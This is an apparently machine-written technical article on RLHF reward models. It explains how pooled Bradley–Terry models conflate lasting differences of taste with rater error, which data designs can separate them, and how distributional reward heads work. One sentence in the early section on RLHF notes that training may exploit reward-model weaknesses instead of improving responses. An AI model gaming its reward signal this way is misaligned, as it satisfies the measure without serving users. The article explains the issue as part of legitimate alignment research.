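# Reward models that separate differences of taste from rater error

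## What a pooled reward model assumes about its raters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much people would favour that response. Developers train it on people's comparisons of two responses to the same prompt, then use its rewards to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

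Raters, the people who compare responses, often disagree. One may want thorough answers from a chatbot while another wants brief ones, and neither would change their mind by next week. But a rater may also have misread a response, or cared so little about the choice that they would choose differently if asked again. The standard reward model uses one reward function for all raters and cannot represent which kind of disagreement produced the data. Several newer models try to separate the two kinds, each by changing part of the standard model.

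### From comparisons to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later work keeps the same outline. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a language model of six billion parameters with a single numerical output in place of its last layer. It was trained on all the pairs from a prompt together, because pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated and a model trained on them in shuffled order overfitted after a single pass.

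Once trained, the reward model replaces the human raters. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher rewards. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without the penalty, training may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving the responses (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

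The step from choices to rewards rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts that raters choose A 50% of the time. This rises to about 73% if A's reward is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 95% if it is three units higher.

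Training then looks for the network weights that make the observed choices most probable. Write aᵢ for the response that the rater chose in comparison i, and bᵢ for the one that lost. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

ℓ = Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, bᵢ) ).

A term in this sum is close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead on reward and strongly negative when it is far behind, so the model's confident mistakes lower ℓ the most. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. They also note that the data determine only differences in reward. Adding ten to the reward of every response changes neither the probabilities nor ℓ, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average reward of the example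 answers their raters wrote.

### What the random part stands for

Economists have a way of reading such a formula that brings out what it leaves open. At the moment of choice, the rater attaches to each response a utility made up of the reward and a random disturbance:

U(A) = r(x, A) + ε_A and U(B) = r(x, B) + ε_B,

and picks whichever is larger. The rater therefore picks A when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than r(x, A) − r(x, B). If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a single-peaked curve with a longer tail on the right), their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of picking A comes out as exactly σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ). The Bradley–Terry model is thus a random-utility model with one particular shape of disturbance.

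The noise term ε contains everything that affects a rater's choice but is not in the reward. It could be random variation within each rater, redrawn for every question, or a stable difference between raters, such as a lasting preference for one sort of answer. For a single question put to a randomly chosen rater, the probability of choosing A is the same in both cases. The scale of ε is also undetermined. If ε is β times as large, the probability becomes σ(Δr/β), where Δr is the reward difference, so a strong preference with heavy noise and a mild preference with light noise can produce the same choice probabilities.

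Developers build a pooled reward model by fitting one reward function to all raters' comparisons, ignoring who made each one. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, call this the "unimodal" assumption. They accept that the Bradley–Terry model allows for noisy choices, but object to the premise that all the choices come from a single utility function plus noise.

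### One hundred raters and two answers

Suppose 100 raters each compare a long answer with a short one, and 50 choose the long one. Let d stand for the reward of the long answer minus that of the short one. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(d) = 50 log σ(d) + 50 log σ(−d),

and its slope is 50 − 100 σ(d). The slope reaches zero when σ(d) = ½, that is, when d = 0. The fitted model therefore gives the two answers the same reward.

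Two different populations could have produced these data. In one, every rater is undecided, and about half would switch if asked again tomorrow. In the other, 50 people always want the long answer and 50 always want the short one. The fit is d = 0 in both cases, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish them.

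What a developer should do next depends on which case holds. If everyone is undecided, either answer will do and there is nothing to fix. If the population is permanently split, any single policy on length disappoints somebody, while a system that adapted to each user could please all 100. Training on the pooled reward helps neither group, because when d is zero the reward favors neither long nor short answers, and the penalty keeps the language model's mix of the two roughly where it was.

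Uneven splits have the same problem, though it is harder to see. If 60 of 100 raters choose the long answer, the fit gives d = log(60/40), about 0.41, which looks like a mild preference that everyone shares. The same value could just as well come from 60 raters who insist on long answers and 40 who can't stand them. When there are many responses and every pair is compared equally often, the pooled reward ranks them as a Borda count would, by how often each beats the others.

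Real agreement rates are ambiguous in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all questions are alike and that a share p of answers goes to the more popular response, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. This result fits a team whose members share a preference but each answer contrary to it on 16% of questions, and it fits equally well a team in which, on any given question, 16% of members sincerely and lastingly prefer the other response. Beyond the overall rate, OpenAI's data offered little evidence for telling these cases apart, because most comparisons had only one rater for reasons of cost.

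### Taste, error and the person term

Here, taste means a lasting difference between people in what they prefer. Error means variation in a person's answers that does not reflect a lasting preference and comes from things like slips, inattention or near-indifference.

Error in this sense need not be anyone's fault. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points to mounting evidence that people struggle with forced comparisons. They hesitate, answer inconsistently, or express anguish at having to choose. One study it cites asked participants whether to give a kidney to a patient who would live ten more years and had one dependent, or to one who would live twenty more years and had none. Someone torn between the two still has to pick, and that pick looks the same in the data as a settled judgement. The undecided half of the example above may include many such people,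 and a model that treated their picks as taste would be learning from random choices.

A person term is the part of a reward model that differs by rater. The simplest version changes r(x, y) to r(x, y, u), where u identifies the rater. The term can capture a rater's taste, but it isn't guaranteed to. If it is flexible enough and the rater supplied only a few comparisons, it will also fit the rater's errors. A latent type is an unobserved group of raters who share a reward function, such as people who always want long answers.

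Researchers have tried four main ways to model differences between raters. A distributional reward head gives each response a spread of possible rewards instead of one number. More disagreement produces a wider spread, but no part of the spread is linked to a particular rater. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models assumes a few latent types of rater and estimates a reward function for each type, along with the share of raters who belong to it. Rater-specific weighting combines a small shared set of reward functions using a separate weight vector for each known rater. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits that vector further into a part common to all raters and a personal deviation. A variational encoder, which Poddar and colleagues use, infers a latent code from a handful of one rater's comparisons. This code is a short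 list of numbers that the reward function receives as an additional input.

### Two datasets that keep raters' identities

Methods that fit a term to each rater need data that record who gave each rating, and such data are scarce. Tests of these models often use the same two collections.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, many of them on personal values or controversial matters, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous identifier links every score to the participant's profile. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later set of experiments on personalised models, used the dataset because few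 others have what such work requires.

Community Alignment is a dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Its 3,603 paid raters, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, repeatedly picked the best of four responses. The raters wrote some of the prompts, and others were fixed in advance so that many people judged the same set of responses. Eldagla and colleagues describe it as a study of 15,000 participants, but that number comes from a separate opinion survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in the same five countries.

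| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues count them | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Share of comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

In PRISM, two people almost never judge the same responses, so a difference between their choices may come from the people or from what they happened to ask about. A model can separate the two only by assuming that a rater's preferences carry over from one prompt to another. In Community Alignment, several people judge the same responses, so we can see directly how opinion divides on one question.

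Differences of taste can also stay hidden because the responses don't differ in ways that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a grieving person who writes to a chatbot. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if both candidates are secular, their choices can't reveal this difference. When the researchers sampled sets of four responses from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised this to 60%, and they used that technique to build Community Alignment. PRISM was built without it. Its opening turns compare different language models, but in every later turn both responses come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues report that these responses are more similar to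 each other and get closer scores. People are likely to be indifferent between near-identical responses and to choose inconsistently, so PRISM's later turns probably contain a larger proportion of error.

### Scoring a model on choices it has not seen

Reward models are usually evaluated by held-out pairwise accuracy. Researchers set some comparisons aside during training, then count how often the model gives the higher reward to the response the rater chose. Guessing scores 50%. No model can achieve a perfect score when raters make mistakes, because it can't predict individual mistakes. The measure also ignores margins, so a lead of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a lead of three units.

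In the example of the 100 raters, a pooled model scores 50% whichever population produced the data. A model with a person term can do better, but only if the raters differ in taste. If half of them always prefer long answers and the other half short ones, a few earlier choices by each rater are enough to predict the rest almost perfectly. If every rater is undecided, earlier choices don't help and the score stays at 50%. Held-out accuracy can therefore help show whether raters differ in taste, provided the held-out choices come from raters whose earlier choices the model has seen.

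A reward model can be tested on held-out comparisons or on held-out raters. Holding out comparisons keeps every rater in the training data but sets aside some of each rater's choices, to test whether a person term fitted to some of a rater's choices predicts the others. Eldagla and colleagues set aside whole conversation turns instead of single pairs, with 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test. Splitting by single pairs could put the same response text in both training and test data.

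Holding out persons means excluding some raters from training. A pooled model can be applied to these new raters directly, but a model with a person term needs some information about each of them to infer that term. In one of their experiments, Eldagla and colleagues therefore fitted the shared part of their model to 140 raters from Community Alignment, froze it, and then fitted a personal part for each of 60 new raters using between 5 and 50 of that rater's pairs. A deployed chatbot would be in the same situation with a new user.

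In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested a pooled reward model on raters it had not been trained on. They divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new raters, against 72.4% on raters from the training groups. The small drop is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the habits of particular contractors, but much weaker evidence that the contractors had the same tastes. If each group contained the same mix of people who want long answers and people who want short ones, a pooled model would be just as accurate on a new group, however sharply the people within each group differed. OpenAI had also chosen its contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so they were probably more alike than a random sample of users.

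## What comparison data can reveal about taste and error

A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the distribution of the data. Whether taste and error are identifiable depends more on what the developer records than on the reward model. It helps to record who made each choice, collect a second answer to the same question, let raters express no preference, or have them choose among three responses instead of two.

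### Anonymous forced choices

Saravanan and colleagues use three numbers to describe what lies behind the answers to one question. Code a choice of response A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and imagine putting the question to one person over and over. That person's answers have some average m. It is 1 for someone who always picks A, 0.8 for someone who picks A 90% of the time, and 0 for someone who is evenly torn. On a share a of these occasions, the person has no strict preference and would rather declare a tie or abstain, but the interface demands a choice, so they pick at random. The three numbers are then:

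- μ, the average direction, which is the mean of m across people;
- τ, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance of m across people;
- α, the hidden ties and abstentions, which is the mean of a across people.

A share (1 + μ)/2 of raters choose A, so anonymous choices fix μ. They don't fix the other two. The theorem gives the exact range that remains: α and τ can take any non-negative values that satisfy

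α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The first limit holds because ties add nothing to the average direction. Even if every other answer pointed the same way, |μ| could not exceed 1 − α. The second holds because m² is never larger than 1 − a, so the mean of m² is at most 1 − α, and τ is that mean minus μ².

When raters split 50–50, μ is zero and the region is a triangle with a different population at each corner. The two firm camps from the example of the 100 raters are at τ = 1 and α = 0. The undecided population could be at either of the other corners. At τ = 0 and α = 0, everyone has a preference each time they look, but it is random each time, with equal odds. At τ = 0 and α = 1, nobody has a preference, and raters chose only because the interface required an answer. Mixtures of the three populations fit equally well.

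A lopsided vote narrows the region only slightly. At 60–40, μ is 0.2 and τ can still be anything up to 0.96. Two people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. OpenAI's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so the average of μ² over questions was about 0.45, and the average τ could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.55.

If two populations produce the same anonymous choices, any test for telling them apart has error rates for the two populations that add up to one, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. The theorem also makes the favorable assumption that people with no preference, when forced to choose, pick each response equally often. If they tend to pick the first one listed, even μ mixes preference with habit.

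Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons also don't settle which response has the highest average reward across people. A 60–40 split in favour of A could come from a mild preference that everyone shares. It could also arise if 75% of people prefer A by 1.38 units of reward and the other 25% prefer B by 6 units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would then win 0.75 × σ(1.38) + 0.25 × σ(−6), or about 60%, of comparisons, yet B would have the higher average reward by about 0.46 units.

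Shirali and colleagues defend average reward as a target for a single policy. A rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off group" depends on each person's arbitrary zero point, while a ranking by the average does not. One might object that the average still depends on the scale of each person's noise. A rater who answers very consistently counts as having strong preferences, even if they are only careful.

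The pooled model's ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by average reward. In one of their examples, three equally common types of rater judge summaries. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third mildly favours medium summaries, giving them 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Yet a medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, so a pooled model ranks it first, although no type strongly favours it.

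### The same question asked twice

Suppose now that some raters answer the same question on two occasions, and call the answers Y₁ and Y₂. For a person whose average answer is m, each has expected value m. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the expected value of the product Y₁Y₂ for that person is m². Averaging over people gives

E[Y₁Y₂] = E[m²] = μ² + τ,

and subtracting the product of the two means leaves

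Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = τ.

So the covariance between the two answers is exactly the persistent disagreement. Error affects each answer separately and drops out.

The same result can be stated without covariances. Two answers coded as ±1 differ with probability (1 − E[product])/2. For two different people this is (1 − μ²)/2, and for one person asked twice it is (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Disagreement between people minus disagreement within a person is therefore τ/2. In a population where half the people pick A 90% of the time and half pick B 90% of the time, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice disagrees with themselves 18% of the time. The gap is 32 percentage points, so τ is 0.64. If OpenAI had asked its contractors again and they had reversed 20% of their choices, the gap would have been 7.4 points and the average τ about 0.15, so the disagreement would have been mostly error.

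All of this depends on the independence of the two errors, which Saravanan and colleagues state as an explicit assumption. People remember things, though. Suppose that with probability c a rater recalls the first answer and simply repeats it, and otherwise answers afresh. For that rater the expected product becomes c + (1 − c)m², and the covariance becomes

τ + c(1 − μ² − τ).

Memory makes error look like taste, especially where error is most common. If c is 0.3, raters who choose at random have an apparent τ of 0.3 instead of 0, while a population split by stable preferences still has a τ of 1. Misreading the same passage both times has a similar effect. Leaving weeks between the two occasions weakens memory, but some people will change their minds in that time, which lowers the covariance. Even a perfect estimate of τ would include stable differences that aren't taste, such as different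 interpretations of the instructions.

Repeated comparisons can't determine α, because a person with no preference who has to choose reverses their choice half the time, and so does a person whose preference is redrawn each time. Letting raters decline to choose solves this. The share who decline is α, and the share who pick A minus the share who pick B is μ. But the option to decline doesn't determine τ, so separating all three populations behind a 50–50 split requires both that option and repeated comparisons.

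| Population behind a 50–50 split | τ | α | Raters who reverse their choice when asked again | Raters who decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference redrawn each time | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a decision rule. If the estimate of α for a question is above 0.15, the developer should query further. If α is low but τ is above 0.15, the system should personalise, and if both are low, it should treat the disagreement as noise and average it away ("denoise"). They tested the rule on synthetic data from three kinds of question: one with τ and α both at 0.02, one with only τ raised to 0.35, and one with only α raised to 0.35. All three had the same set of values for μ, so it was impossible to tell them apart using anonymous choices.

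Each question had 512 anonymous choices, 2 to 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of answers with an option to abstain. A rule that used only the anonymous choices performed near chance. Adding repeats was enough to identify the questions that needed personalisation but not those that needed a further query, and adding abstentions instead had the reverse result. The rule recovered all three actions only when it used both.

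The test confirms the algebra, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulated raters obey the theorem's assumptions by construction. It does not show that people answer independently the second time. It also shows that an estimate for a single question is noisy. With 64 repeat pairs, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, nearly the whole distance between 0.02 and the threshold of 0.15. Under the rule's formal guarantee, which is conservative, being 95% sure of the right action on one such question would require about 9,000 repeat pairs and 36,000 anonymous choices. Estimating the average τ over a whole dataset needs far fewer answers per question. With a thousand questions, each with one repeat pair and one pair of answers from two different people, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.045.

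### Different questions, each answered once

Most preference datasets with rater identities contain few deliberate repeats. But they do contain each rater's answers to many different questions, which can also reveal taste.

Suppose half of raters lean towards A on two questions, the other half lean towards B on both, and each person follows their lean 90% of the time. Each question on its own splits 50–50. But a rater's two answers match if both follow the lean or both go against it, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Among 100 raters, about 82 would give matching answers, compared with about 50 if every answer were a coin toss. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference.

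The reasoning is similar to that for repeats. If errors on the two questions are independent, the covariance between a person's answers equals the covariance between their average answers, m₁ and m₂. In the example it is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which equals τ because the two types divide in the same way on both questions. In general, it measures only the persistent disagreement that the two questions share. A covariance can't exceed the geometric mean of the two variances, here those of m₁ and m₂. Since τ is at most 1, a covariance of 0.64 means that τ is at least 0.64², or about 0.41, on each question. The data therefore set a lower limit on taste, but no upper limit beyond the one already set by anonymous choices.

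The lower limit can be zero even when all disagreement comes from taste. Suppose people have a firm and permanent view on every question, but their view on one question tells you nothing about their view on the next. On each question, half of them want A and half want B. If you ask this population ten questions, all 1,024 possible patterns of answers are equally common, just as they would be if everyone tossed a coin each time. The two populations produce the same data for any number of raters and questions, even if each answer is linked to its rater, although τ is 1 throughout in the first and 0 in the second. Saravanan and colleagues cover such cases with a construction in their appendix, which lets you choose τ and α separately for each question and build a population in which the tastes behind different questions are independent. Asking the same people a single question more than once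 would distinguish those with firm views from the coin-tossers.

A model fitted without repeated judgments has to assume that tastes carry over between questions. Depending on the model, each rater has one latent type, one set of weights, or one latent code from a variational encoder, which applies to every prompt and pair of responses. This assumption is reasonable, since someone who wants brevity in one answer will often want it in the next. But some tastes are specific to a question, such as a liking for one particular joke, and the model will count these as error, making its estimate of error too high. If adding a person term doesn't improve held-out accuracy, raters may have no lasting tastes, or their tastes may not transfer in the way the model requires.

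Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show how much such an assumption can buy. Let a rater's reward be β·ψ(x, y), where ψ is a known list of features of the prompt and response, and β is the rater's own list of weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing response 1 over response 2 are

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β·( ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂) ).

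This is a linear equation in β. Knowing p for as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features would be enough to solve for a single rater's weights without data from other raters. But a rater gives only one answer per comparison, which is a noisy indication of p, so in practice it takes many more comparisons than features. PRISM and Community Alignment contain so few comparisons per rater that this could work for a handful of features but not for the thousands of dimensions inside a language model. Methods for real datasets therefore also have to use other raters' answers. That is enough to recover the types in a mixture of Bradley–Terry models only under certain conditions.

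### What a second label from the same rater buys

Shirali and colleagues found a use for linked answers even when the aim is a single policy for everyone. Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the population as one person with the average reward difference Δ. The actual share of people who prefer the second response is closer to

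σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and V is the variance of the reward difference between types. When people differ a lot, V is large and the plain DPO formula is badly off. They prove that no M-estimator, a broad class of methods that includes ordinary reward-model training, can estimate V consistently from anonymous data.

Two comparisons labelled by the same person are enough to get around this. The researchers train an auxiliary model that takes two comparisons and predicts the probability that one person picks the second response in both. They then give it the same comparison twice. If p is a type's probability of picking the second response, the output estimates the mean of p² across types. When they instead pair the comparison with a copy that has the two responses swapped, the output estimates the mean of p(1 − p). The two outputs add up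 to the mean of p, so they can be used to calculate the variance of p between types. That variance is τ/4, because m = 2p − 1. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic function at Δ approximates V.

This procedure does not require any rater to answer the same question twice. If no rater does so in the training data, the auxiliary model has to extrapolate from pairs of different comparisons to the repeated comparison that the method needs, and the method assumes that this extrapolation is accurate. For the population with firm but unrelated views, the model would learn that one answer never helps to predict another, and V would come out as zero. A few real repeats in the data would show whether the extrapolation can be trusted.

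In a small simulation with three equally common types, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the policy with the highest average reward favoured two groups of responses on either side. The correction moved DPO towards those two groups, and a stronger correction than the theory prescribes moved it further. Because the correction is still an approximation, Shirali and colleagues turn to much richer data to learn the best policy exactly. In these data, someone of every type labels every comparison, and their training loss uses only the unanimous cases. With Bradley–Terry raters, the odds that all types choose the second response rather than all choosing the first are exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …), where Δᵢ is the reward difference for type i. The sum of the reward differences, and therefore their average, can be estimated from the unanimous cases.

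They tried this on chatbot comparisons that they relabelled with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. The loss discards every comparison on which the types disagree, and they prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this direct kind must do the same. To use those comparisons, a developer has to fit a reward function to each type and then average them.

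### Choosing among three responses

Instead of asking a rater again, a developer can ask for a choice among more responses. Chidambaram and colleagues examined the case in which each person makes one anonymous choice and rewards are linear in known features. With two responses, the distribution of weights in the population is not identifiable. If half the raters have weights β and half have −β, the share who prefer the first response, when the features differ by d, is

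½ σ(β·d) + ½ σ(−β·d) = ½.

People with opposite weights cancel out, and pairwise data can't show how many of them there are or how strongly they feel. This holds for every pair of responses, so varying the pairs doesn't help.

A choice among three responses can distinguish opposing tastes from indifference, even when pairwise choices can't. Suppose responses differ only in length, coded −1 for short, 0 for medium and 1 for long, and half the raters give length a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. Any two of these responses split the raters 50–50, as they would if nobody cared about length. When raters choose among all three, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Raters who like length pick the long response 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%, and the other raters do the reverse. Overall, the long and short responses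 get 44% each and the medium one gets 12%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third.

In 2012, the econometrician Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved the general result that one choice per person among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights, under certain conditions. The distribution must not have extremely heavy tails, the features must vary freely in every direction, including through very small differences, and what a person sees must be unrelated to their weights. The last condition is doubtful where people write their own prompts, as in PRISM, because those who care about religion, for example, will ask about it more. The proof also requires linear rewards and noise with exactly the shape the logistic model prescribes. Chidambaram and colleagues leave extensions beyond linear rewards as an open question.

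They tested this with simulated people. They defined three personalities as weights on five traits, made two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated person choose once between two or among three short self-descriptions. They then fitted a separate language model to each latent type. As the theory predicted, three-way choices improved accuracy on the two opposed personalities, from 52% and 55% to 58% for both. Accuracy on the third personality fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models trained on plenty of data with the true types known reached 71% to 77%, so most of the gap remained. Identifiability guarantees that the data contain enough information to recover the types, but an algorithm may still fail to do so with a realistic sample.

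Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any features. They model the utilities of responses as jointly normal across choices, so that liking one response can go together with liking another. A personalised system would use these correlations to predict a new choice from an old one, but pairwise comparisons don't identify them. For any list of three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations produce the same pairwise results. For example, when all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

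Suppose the grieving person gets two replies that draw on faith and one secular reply, all three have the same average utility, and each pair splits evenly. If people's liking for one religious reply is unrelated to their liking for the other, each of the three replies wins a third of three-way choices. If people who like one religious reply nearly always like the other, those two split the same supporters, and the secular reply wins close to half. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, up to a zero point and a unit of scale that no choice data could reveal. Their result covers a fixed list of responses that many people judge. Applying it to a chatbot, which produces new text every time, again requires an assumption about how utilities depend on the text.

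Existing datasets contain some of this information, since the raters for Community Alignment and InstructGPT judged at least four responses at a time. But a single choice can't show that a preference lasts, however many responses the rater chooses from. The 44–12–44 split between long, medium and short answers would be the same if each person's preference for either long or short answers changed at random from day to day. Telling the two cases apart requires a second choice by the same person on another day. Someone who picked the long answer the first time will pick it again with a probability of 85% if the preference is lasting, but only 44% if it changes daily.

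## Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. They also proposed a reward head that outputs a distribution, with a wide spread of rewards for responses that people judge differently. This keeps some of the information that the ranking loses.

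### The ranking a pooled model learns

The Borda count of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from the same set. A response ties with itself, and a tie counts as half. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a model that can give each response any reward.

The proof is short. Training ends where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero for every response, which for a response A means

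Σ_C σ( r(A) − r(C) ) = Σ_C P(A preferred to C).

The model's average predicted win rate for A therefore equals A's actual average win rate. This predicted rate rises with r(A), so a response with a higher Borda count must get a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry.

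An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much this ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. Sixty percent of raters value response A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value B at 3, and the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0, value B at 1. Everyone values C at 2, and raters always pick the response they value more.

| Response | Average utility | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
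|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average, and a majority of raters prefer it to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count. A pooled model fitted to these win rates predicts that 54% of raters would choose B over A, but 60% choose A.

Borda count ignores how much people care. A response's Borda count is the share of responses it beats in each rater's ranking, averaged over raters. If A's utility to its supporters were 1,000 instead of 10, its average utility would rise to 600, but its Borda count would stay at 0.57. When a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, the share of responses beaten rises steeply with utility in the middle and flattens towards both ends, so very high and very low utilities count for less than they would in an average.

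Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. For the others, this information may decide whether they can afford to go. Training on all users' pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. But the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring widely acceptable responses over polarising ones, which critics see as a bias towards blandness.

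The two rankings agree if the differences between raters have the same distribution for every response and are independent from one response to the next. A real reward model can match neither ranking, because a developer's choices change the voting rule. Many developers first reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win and puts A first in the example. A real network also can't set each reward freely, because all its rewards depend on the same weights. In some constructed cases, a reward model with this restriction gives the lower reward to a response that every rater prefers.

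### Two kinds of distributional head

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. The output heads of their reward models estimate how a response's utility varies with hidden context.

The mean-and-variance head outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the reward as normally distributed. To predict a choice between A and B, it imagines an independent draw from each distribution and calculates how often A's is higher:

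P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If A's mean is one unit higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters choose A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%.

The categorical head divides the reward scale into ten evenly spaced levels and outputs a probability for each. Unlike a normal distribution, this one can have two peaks. The chance that A wins is the probability that A's level is higher than B's, plus half the probability of a tie. For both heads, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice.

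The head cannot learn spread from a single pair of responses, since a 60–40 split fits both a small difference in average utility with narrow distributions and a large difference with wide ones. It learns spread from how one response compares with many others. In a test on synthetic data, Siththaranjan and colleagues represented responses as numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal odds, so the average still equalled the number.

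A response at 0.9 then wins half the time, whether against a poor response at 0.1 or a good one at 0.7. A single reward per response cannot produce this pattern, but a wide distribution comes close. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count and ranked the fifth of responses with the highest average utility equal to responses at around 0.4. The distributional heads gave that fifth a much wider spread than the rest.

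To sum up a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = Var(μ) / ( Var(μ) + average s² ).

The statistic r² is the share of all variation in reward that comes from differences between responses' means. They attribute the remainder, 1 − r², to hidden context. This remainder is not meant to shrink with more data, because it represents variation in people's judgements rather than a shortage of comparisons.

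### A test with planted disagreement

The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters compared half of its responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but a model trained on both halves isn't given the objective each rater used. At first, the models could still infer it from the prompts, because those in the harmlessness half mostly tried to provoke bad behaviour and those in the helpfulness half mostly didn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel them for the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

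They then trained reward models based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. With the mean-and-variance head, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both together. The categorical head gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both heads detected the planted disagreement, but the level of r² depended heavily on the head. For example, the mean-and-variance head gave 0.53 on the mixed labels, while the categorical head gave the same value on harmlessness labels alone. One likely reason is that the researchers stabilised the categorical head with a bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which widens the distributions regardless of how the raters label.

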